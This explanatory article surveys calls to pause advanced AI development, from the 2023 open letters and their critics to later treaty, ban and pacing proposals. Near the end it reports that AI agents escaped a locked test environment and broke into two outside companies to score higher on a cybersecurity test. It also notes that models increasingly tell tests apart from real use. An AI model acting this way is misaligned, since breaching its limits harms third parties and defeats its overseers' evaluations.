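# Calls for a pause in advanced AI development and the arguments against pausing

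## What a pause in AI development means

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a specified kind of AI work, most often the training of systems more powerful than those already in use. Supporters argue that AI is improving faster than researchers can learn to control it or governments can write laws for it. Opponents answer that a pause would mean giving up the technology's benefits, or leaving them to whoever kept going, and that rules on testing and use can deal with the dangers while the work continues. The debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, analyse images and carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

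"Pause" can mean anything from a six-week delay inside one of those companies to a worldwide ban with no end date, so this section first describes the work that would stop.

### How developers build a frontier model, and where they can stop

Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer owns or rents. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The developer also gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet and removes duplicates, harmful content and sometimes dangerous knowledge.

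The next step is the training run, the computation that turns data into a model. A model is a network of simple units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. During pre-training, the first stage, a program feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular use. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification. Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, web access, content filters and other software, and the company releases it. Some companies sell access and keep the weights private, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Companies continue to monitor and update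 their models after release.

Development can stop at any of these points, but the effects differ. A government that controls the supply of chips can prevent a training run from starting. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe ways to do this: processors with a built-in limit on computation, a global chip register, identity checks on buyers, and export controls. They concede that some of these measures, especially the modified processors, are not ready for use. One of them founded the campaign group PauseAI.

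Other proposals would pause the training run itself. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that pauses pre-training can still improve its existing model through post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. Competitors can also copy some of that progress by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The report cites a case in which this reportedly cost about $10,000. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it spreads powerful capabilities but doesn't directly advance the frontier.

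Withholding a finished model protects the public from its misuse, but the company's staff can still use it internally, even to build its successor. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, describes a limited Anthropic rule against this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. After release, a company can still cut off access to a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

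### Pause, moratorium, pacing, conditional pause, guardrails

Companies can pause AI development voluntarily, or governments can impose or back a pause, which is called a moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt calls for a moratorium on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He wants governments to act because he sees no sign that companies can or will stop by themselves.

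Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable systems improve, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), writing as head of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align their models (to make them behave as people intend) and to safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it also announces the six-week delay. A reader, StanislavKrym (2026), posted that passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Both "pacing" and "pausing" are fair descriptions, because the company paused one stage of its work to slow its overall progress.

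A conditional pause is a commitment to stop development if a stated danger sign appears and to restart when stated conditions are met. In its safety framework, Meta commits to stop development if it judges that a model has reached a critical level of risk and that the company cannot reduce that risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this policy half marks. The commitment and the decision process were clear, but Meta gave too little detail on how development would stop and did not cover withdrawing models already in use.

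Guardrails are binding rules that let development continue, such as testing and reporting requirements and bans on certain uses. They can closely resemble a conditional pause. Amodei has also called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Under such a law, a developer below the threshold would be subject to guardrails, while one above it without those improvements would have to stop. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal on extinction risk, combines guardrails and a conditional pause. Most AI development would fall below a "danger threshold" and continue as usual, work above that threshold would need review, and work above a higher "moratorium threshold" could continue only inside a single secure international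 consortium.

Two other demands are also described as pauses. One is for a pause in applying AI rules, such as the European Union's postponement of duties for high-risk systems. This is nearly the opposite request, because it delays regulation while development continues. The other is for a halt to building data centres. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that American voters want a pause on AI itself and that the way to get it is to target the chips.

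### Five questions for any proposal

Proposals for a pause differ on what stops, who must stop, for how long, who enforces it and what allows a restart. A bill that said only "Nobody may train dangerously powerful AI" would leave these questions open, and no company could tell whether the bill applied to its work.

The drafters need a measure of "dangerously powerful". Tests of a finished model come too late and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, so they use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend it as an indirect but countable proxy for risk. *Taking control* sets its moratorium threshold at 10²⁴ operations, while Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ as an example of a figure that regulatory proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. The drafters choose 10²⁶ and count post-training as well as pre-training. Better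 methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, which makes any threshold go out of date, so the bill also creates an expert panel to revise it.

A parliament that drafts a bill to pause AI training can bind the data centres in its own country, but must accept that foreign laboratories will continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the United States, where most frontier development takes place, could pause alone for a short time, but that a long pause must be global. Anthropic sets a stricter condition even for a temporary pause. According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), the company said that a real pause would require several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

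One proposal fixes the length of a pause at twelve months. The best-known request, an open letter from March 2023, was for at least six months. Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks, and WPXI reports that the company will extend it if safety progress falls short by January. A long pause also needs exceptions that a short one doesn't. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would let narrow systems for biology and medicine continue throughout, and would permit more kinds of work as understanding improves.

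Enforcement takes the most drafting. Al Ramiah and colleagues separate writing the rule, enforcing it and verifying afterwards that people complied, and they compare these to a tax code, tax withheld from wages and an audit. Suppose the bill requires the owner of any cluster (a set of linked chips) faster than 10²⁰ operations per second to register it and open its logs to inspectors. Real regulatory proposals use that threshold, but it is far too high here, because an unregistered cluster just below it, running at full speed, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. With a threshold of 10¹⁸, the same run would take more than three years, well beyond the end of the pause, unless somebody linked several small clusters together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that advances in spreading training over many sites have made large central facilities less necessary. A voluntary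 pause has none of these enforcement mechanisms. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the training begin.

The last part of a pause is the condition for restarting. The hypothetical bill lapses after twelve months unless parliament renews it. If an amendment replaced that clause with one allowing training to resume once a public institute certifies it as safe, the bill would become a ban of unknown length, even with the same threshold and inspectors. Actual proposals vary just as widely. Anthropic will decide for itself when to restart. Hunt backs a stop until there is scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, with strong public support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would lift its halt once there is "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe.

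### Who has to prove what

The restart clause reflects a disagreement about the burden of proof. Development could continue by default unless somebody shows danger, or wait until somebody shows safety. Because the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of default largely determines the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may impose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed.

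Amodei holds a cautious form of the first default. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The argument for this default is that delay would leave diseases uncured for longer and might let authoritarian states take the lead, while many of the worst dangers are still forecasts. Its weakness is that developers may not recognize when they should stop. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong and then act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability before release.

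The second default makes most sense to people who think a serious failure could be permanent, since later evidence would not help. But if tests cannot rule out unknown failures, as Al Ramiah and colleagues argue, a developer who must prove safety by testing may never be able to start. Whoever judges when "consensus" or "justified confidence" has been reached would also hold a great deal of power over the industry.

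### The evidence that bears on the dispute

Texts and official statements can establish what each side asked for and promised, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone kept a promise. Some documents deserve more trust than others. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's delay also appears in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, and therefore accepts that the company did delay something.

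*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formally models a pause as extra time at one level of capability. If computing power does not grow and nobody learns anything from the pause, pausing only adds risk. The added exposure is ΔH = δw, where δ is the length of the pause in months and w is the risk of each month spent with the existing model. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory passes through the later stages faster afterwards and spends less time exposed to their risks, so an early pause can lower the total risk. This result assumes that the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed, which would have to be tested separately. If the danger rises more steeply, the catch-up could add risk.

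Past pauses by scientists and companies can show whether people stop when they say they will, whether they keep to the pause, and what they do with the time. Examples from other fields are relevant only to the extent that those fields resemble AI. Surveys can test claims about what voters want, such as Krueger's, and record how dangerous researchers think AI is. These results are evidence of public consent and expert opinion more than of the danger itself.

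The record of existing rules is most relevant to the alternative to a pause, because it can show whether guardrails arrive in time, whether anyone enforces them and whether they catch what they are meant to catch. That record is short so far. At the start of 2026, AI risk management was still largely voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified only a few legal regimes that had begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

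## The open letters of 2023 and where they disagreed

In an open letter published on 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI development. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most powerful AI system on the market, two weeks earlier. Over the next seven months, other researchers, campaigners and professional bodies published their own statements. Some thought six months was far too short. Others thought the institute was worried about the wrong danger, or wanted more organisations to build large models and to do so in public. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about AI that did not include a call for a pause.

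### What the March letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. It asks whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. It says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This claim concerns who has the right to decide, so it would hold even if the companies were sure to build safe systems. It is in tension with the rest of the letter, which first asks those same leaders to stop voluntarily and turns to governments only if they don't.

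The signatories then say that developers should build stronger systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with better justification required for larger possible effects. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. In support, they quote OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of computing power. They say that point has come. Their evidence for the timing is weaker, because for the claim that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" they cite a study of GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers and OpenAI's own technical report, and both companies stood to gain if GPT-4 looked impressive.

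The central demand of "Pause Giant AI Experiments" is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange a pause quickly. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

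Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated three days after the letter, answered that training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not specify the threshold. Choosing one would have been awkward because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, and a rival laboratory could only have guessed whether its next run was above the threshold.

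During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which say that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require for a conviction. A medicine with known side effects, for example, can meet the OECD standard.

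Governments had their own list of work to do in parallel:

- set up new regulators for AI
- track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- require watermarks and similar marks that identify synthetic media
- build a system of auditing and certification
- make someone liable for harm that AI causes
- fund safety research and the institutions that would handle economic and political disruption

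Nearly all of these are guardrails or support for them, and governments could have adopted every one without asking anybody to stop training.

The letter sets a minimum of six months but doesn't specify when development could restart. Read literally, the pause would last until somebody met the letter's standards of confidence and safety. The institute made a more modest case in its FAQs. It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would let racing companies coordinate and would "channel the political will" for the rest. It also told people who feared foreign competition that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but a pause long enough to build the institutions might also be long enough for a rival to exploit.

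### Who signed, and Bengio's reasons

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in its first coverage. The institute's count reached 27,565 by 5 May and later passed 30,000. In its FAQs, the institute claimed that the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The best-known included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The AI researchers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion.

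Few signatories of the pause letter came from the laboratories that would have had to stop. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that no OpenAI employees were on the list at launch, although the name of the company's head, Sam Altman, had briefly appeared. At least four Google employees had signed, three of them from its AI laboratory DeepMind.

The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting a few experts, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, so Bengio's account is more informative than most. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He changed his mind because progress had been unexpectedly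 fast and because companies had begun to behave differently after ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, intensified competition. He feared that they would drop the habits of transparency and open science they had built up over a decade, and that the less cautious ones would get ahead by cutting back on prudence and ethical oversight.

His view of the danger was less alarming than the letter's. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He worried more that people might misuse such tools, especially in politics, through bad intentions or a failure to grasp the consequences, and that power might become concentrated in a few hands. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, because he thought distant risks were more uncertain and harm to people alive today was more tangible.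 He wanted public money for AI in neglected fields such as health and climate, and international treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

Bengio called the hope that companies would slow down "slim". He signed the letter to alert the public and start a debate about choices society would have to make anyway. When asked whether a six-month pause was futile, he compared the effort to climate policy, where every step that reduces future damage is worth taking even if the whole campaign seems to be failing. This is a good argument for speaking up but a weaker one for this particular pause, since someone could start the same debate by asking for a different measure.

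### Present harms

The first footnote in the institute's letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, were unhappy with the citation and published a reply on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

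They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes a product sound sentient, which leads people to trust its output too readily and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. They said such talk also draws attention away from harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces old prejudices, and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make synthetic media recognisable, and take responsibility for their products' output.

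The four authors also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions, and they applied the same objection to the signatories, writing that academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money should not decide either. They wanted the people most affected by AI systems to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who filter disturbing output. They didn't discuss whether six months was the right length for a pause. A pause mainly concerns the speed of development, and they thought it mattered more what companies build and for whose profit.

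The institute replied in its FAQs that it took present harms seriously and that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive. The texts support this, since both call for ways to recognise synthetic media and for someone to be held responsible for harm caused by AI. The dispute over attention is harder to resolve, because a parliament has limited time and the letter's most prominent demand concerned systems that did not exist yet. Still, this criticism applies more to the letter than to everyone who signed it. Bengio's reasons for signing included concentrated power and discrimination, which were also themes of the reply to the letter.

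### Six months as too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about advanced AI for two decades and refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed, but that they were "asking for too little". Nate Soares, who ran the institute, did sign.

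The signatories had written of human-competitive systems, but Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in AI smarter than any human, and that a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He argued that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system care about people, and that one that didn't care would use the world's resources for its own ends and win any conflict with humans. Researchers couldn't learn from failures as they normally do, because the first failure would kill everyone. It took more than 60 years to get from the idea of AI to the abilities of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, which would require a stop of about thirty years.

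Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, though he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track all sales of such chips, and cap the computing power allowed for any training run, lowering the cap as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, members should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, but Yudkowsky explained two days later that he meant conventional attacks, carried out even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. He granted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

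Yudkowsky is more consistent than the institute about when to restart. If nobody may build stronger systems until they are demonstrably safe, the pause has to last as long as the science takes, and there is no reason to expect that to be six months. But his argument depends on his belief that superhuman AI under present conditions would almost certainly kill everyone, which he supports in the article mostly with analogies, such as a child playing chess against a strong computer. A reader who puts the chance at one in ten could still want a long moratorium, but would find it much harder to accept a risk of nuclear war to enforce it.

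### Building in the open instead of stopping

LAION, a German association that assembled a large public dataset for training image generators, proposed more development under public control. Its petition on openPetition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), collected 3,627 signatures. It asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to fund an international supercomputer with 100,000 specialised chips for training open models. LAION wanted open models as large and powerful as GPT-4 "as quickly as possible", according to heise's *Open-source AI*. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), a comment of 13 April, presented the plan as an alternative to the moratorium.

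To address safety, LAION proposed attaching open safety laboratories to the supercomputer, with public funding and qualified experts. They would work under "regulations issued by democratic institutions", which LAION said would deal with the risks "without dampening progress". A copy of GPT-4 would not have broken the pause, since the institute objected only to stronger systems. But the institute thought that there was already a dangerous race, and LAION's plan would have added another competitor. Publishing the weights would also have made any mistake irreversible, whatever the safety laboratories found later. In its favour, the plan would have let independent scientists study large models directly. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply argued for this too, at least as far as disclosure went.

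Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, attacked the pause in an online discussion on 7 April 2023. LeCun accepted government regulation of products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development, and he likened the call for a delay to a new obscurantism. Ng thought that better models would bring large benefits in fields such as education and health care. He also argued that only governments could make every team stop, and that it would set a terrible precedent if they halted a technology they did not understand. LeCun's distinction between products and research works for most software, but less well for frontier models, which companies can use internally without selling them.

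Both men later signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the first international AI safety summit opened in Britain. More than 70 people signed at first. They accepted that open models carry risks, but said the same of closed ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned against the idea that tight private control of the largest models is the only protection from large-scale harm. The statement asked for independent research, public accountability and lower barriers for new companies. It took no position on a pause in training, and was aimed instead at rules that only the biggest firms could afford to meet.

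In July, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing (formerly the British Computer Society), gathered more than 1,300 signatures for a letter that called AI a force for good and denied that it is an existential threat to humanity. The signatories said AI's benefits depended on getting critical decisions about its development and use right, and they called for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation. They wanted much of what the Future of Life Institute had asked of governments, but rejected the fear behind those requests.

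### A warning without a pause

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the stated aim was to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. David Krueger, a Montreal researcher, had suggested a single sentence because it could draw a broader consensus than a long letter.

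The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among its signers, none of whom was a prominent signatory of the March letter. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed as well. Hinton, a Turing Award winner like Bengio, had left Google that year to warn about AI.

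The sentence gained broad support but contains no measure, deadline or duty, so a company head could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day. Critics suspected that it was a public relations exercise, or an attempt by large companies to shape the coming rules in their favour. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, spoke of putting "guardrails in place" and of global cooperation like that on nuclear risk, but the signatories had not committed to either.

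Some people who backed the May statement on extinction had publicly opposed the pause, so its signatures can't all be counted as support for stopping. Hinton signed the statement but thought the pause made no sense because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023). Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder, also backed the statement and criticised the pause.

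| Text, all 2023 | Main danger | Remedy | View of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March | A race to build systems nobody can control | Pause, audited safety protocols, new regulators | At least six months, above GPT-4 |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March | Superhuman AI kills everyone | Shut down large training runs worldwide, by force if necessary | Indefinite |
| "Stochastic Parrots" reply, DAIR, March | Exploitation, synthetic media and concentrated power today | Disclosure, and companies that answer for their products | Speed is the wrong focus |
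| LAION, spring | Loss of technological independence | Public supercomputer, open models, open safety laboratories | Against |
| LeCun and Ng, April | Lost knowledge and benefits | Regulate products and leave research free | Against |
| Center for AI Safety, May | Extinction | A "global priority", with no measure named | None stated |
| BCS, July | Poor decisions about how people build and use AI | Professional standards, code of conduct, regulation | None requested |
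| *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, October | A few companies in sole control | Open models, independent research, lower barriers | None stated |

### What the signatures are worth

Some early signatures on the March letter were false, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute said the letter had leaked before it was ready to publish, which let people add names maliciously. It said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The Center for AI Safety's much shorter list is more reliable because the Center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

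Even genuine signatures don't measure how many experts hold a view. The organisers chose whom to approach, and people who disagreed had nothing to sign. Comparing 27,565 names with BCS's 1,300 doesn't show which view had more support, because nobody knows how many people read either text and declined to sign. Surveys that sample from a known group are better suited to measuring expert opinion.

Motives are also hard to infer from a signature. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told Perrigo that he signed because corporate responsibility seemed to have gone out of fashion. Simeon Campos, who runs the safety company SaferAI, wanted time to develop kinds of AI that engineers could formally verify. Others had money or rivalries at stake. Musk's foundation was the largest listed donor to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, and Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018. The same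 suspicion applies to opponents of a pause, because LeCun worked for a company that would have had to stop. None of this makes an argument wrong, but it is a reason to assess the argument before considering who made it.

Signatures are better evidence on narrower points. Those from March 2023 showed that people within the field also worried about the speed of AI development. In May, the heads of three leading laboratories went on record that it might cause human extinction, which makes their later conduct easier to judge.

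### After the six months

The six months ran out at the end of September 2023, and no laboratory had paused in response. Musk had told a conference in France in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had called the matter a collective action problem, meaning that each company might gain if all stopped but would lose by stopping alone. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, told the *Financial Times* that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". Governments imposed no moratorium either, and France's digital affairs minister rejected the idea.

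OpenAI's conduct is a little harder to classify. In April 2023 Altman complained that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For some months, the company the letter was mainly about may have been doing roughly what the signatories wanted, for its own reasons. Nobody outside OpenAI could verify this, and Altman did not commit to how long it would last or to any condition for restarting. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

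By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, had counted more than 30 publicly announced models of GPT-4's scale, from developers in several countries. A pause at that level would have needed the consent of a handful of companies in 2023, but many more two years later.

The letter did better at getting attention, which is what Bengio had hoped for. That same week, a Washington policy group asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, urged governments to apply its ethical framework for AI. The Future of Life Institute claimed some credit for the momentum, but it is unclear how much it deserves, because GPT-4 had come out that month and would have alarmed people anyway. Campaigners and scientists made new appeals in 2025 and 2026,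 several of them directly to governments.

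## What later calls ask for: a ban, a treaty or a slower pace

After 2023, campaigners and many scientists dropped the six-month limit and asked for a treaty or a ban that would last until somebody could show that stronger AI was safe. In 2026, employees and heads of the AI companies asked for a way to slow development without stopping it.

### A treaty and an agency that grants permission

PauseAI, founded by the Dutch engineer Joep Meindertsma, wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. The treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval both to release a system and to train any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network). Developers could train general systems more powerful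 than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed".

One billion parameters is a very low threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so the agency would spend much of its time on harmless projects by students and small firms. PauseAI gives the number only as an example, and one version of the proposal sets the threshold for the stricter rule at 10¹² parameters or 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which far fewer developers reach. The word "guaranteed" is a bigger problem. Engineers show that a bridge's chance of collapse is below an agreed figure, not that the bridge is literally guaranteed to stand. Without such a figure, the agency could refuse every application or approve whatever it liked.

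PauseAI wants the pause to be global because no country or company will stop for long and risk its competitive position while others continue. Under a copy of the proposal on the site AI for Less Suffering, a "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could also block the use of a superhuman system even if it were safe, for example because they objected to the values its makers had given it. Safety alone would therefore not end the pause, and how easily countries could prolong it would depend heavily on the size of the coalition required. Every UN member would also have to sign the treaty, so any government could hold it up at the start by refusing.

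### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much shorter text than its 2023 letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The reasons given include economic displacement, the loss of civil liberties and human control, threats to national security and possible extinction. In its press release, the institute added that the ban would still allow AI tools that could help solve pressing problems.

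The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the institute's count later reached 71,390. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute sought this breadth to make it widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

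The 2023 letter was fairly precise about what should stop but vague about when it could resume. The 2025 statement has clearer conditions for resuming but hardly defines what should stop. It sets no threshold, so a company can keep training new models and maintain each time that the result falls short of superintelligence. It also doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, or who would decide when scientists agree and whose public has to consent.

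US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies backed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who stressed that he spoke only for himself. The bill has little chance of passing in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

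The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion depends on whose ability counts and at which tasks. The second would be very hard to test, because no laboratory can safely let a model attempt it. The ban also goes further than the 2025 statement, because lifting it would require a new law even if there were scientific consensus.

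Campaigners made a similar demand at rallies in about twenty cities on 14 November 2026. The movement Stop The AI Race organised the rallies, its fourth protest since March, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The protesters wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence when the two presidents met in Shenzhen the following week. In Paris they marched with Pause IA, PauseAI's French branch. The planned route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). Clémence Peyrot, who runs Pause IA, told the news agency AFP that the race would end only if states agreed to a treaty, because people could not trust companies to guarantee their safety.

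Peyrot put the Paris turnout at about a hundred, and San Francisco had about 150. La Tribune's *A Paris et dans le monde, les inquiets de l'intelligence artificielle* reported that fewer than ten people came to Pause IA's first Paris rally in May 2024, along with nearly as many journalists. Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) reported that the authorities expected 30,000 to 60,000 people across all the protests in Paris that Saturday, most of which were unrelated to AI.

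### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The March 2023 pause letter, by contrast, had no signatures from OpenAI employees at launch.

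The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped the letter attract so many senior people, because someone who opposes a slowdown today can still want the means to slow down later. The letter also postpones the hardest decisions, such as what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it and how large it should be.

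The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

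### AI that helps to build AI

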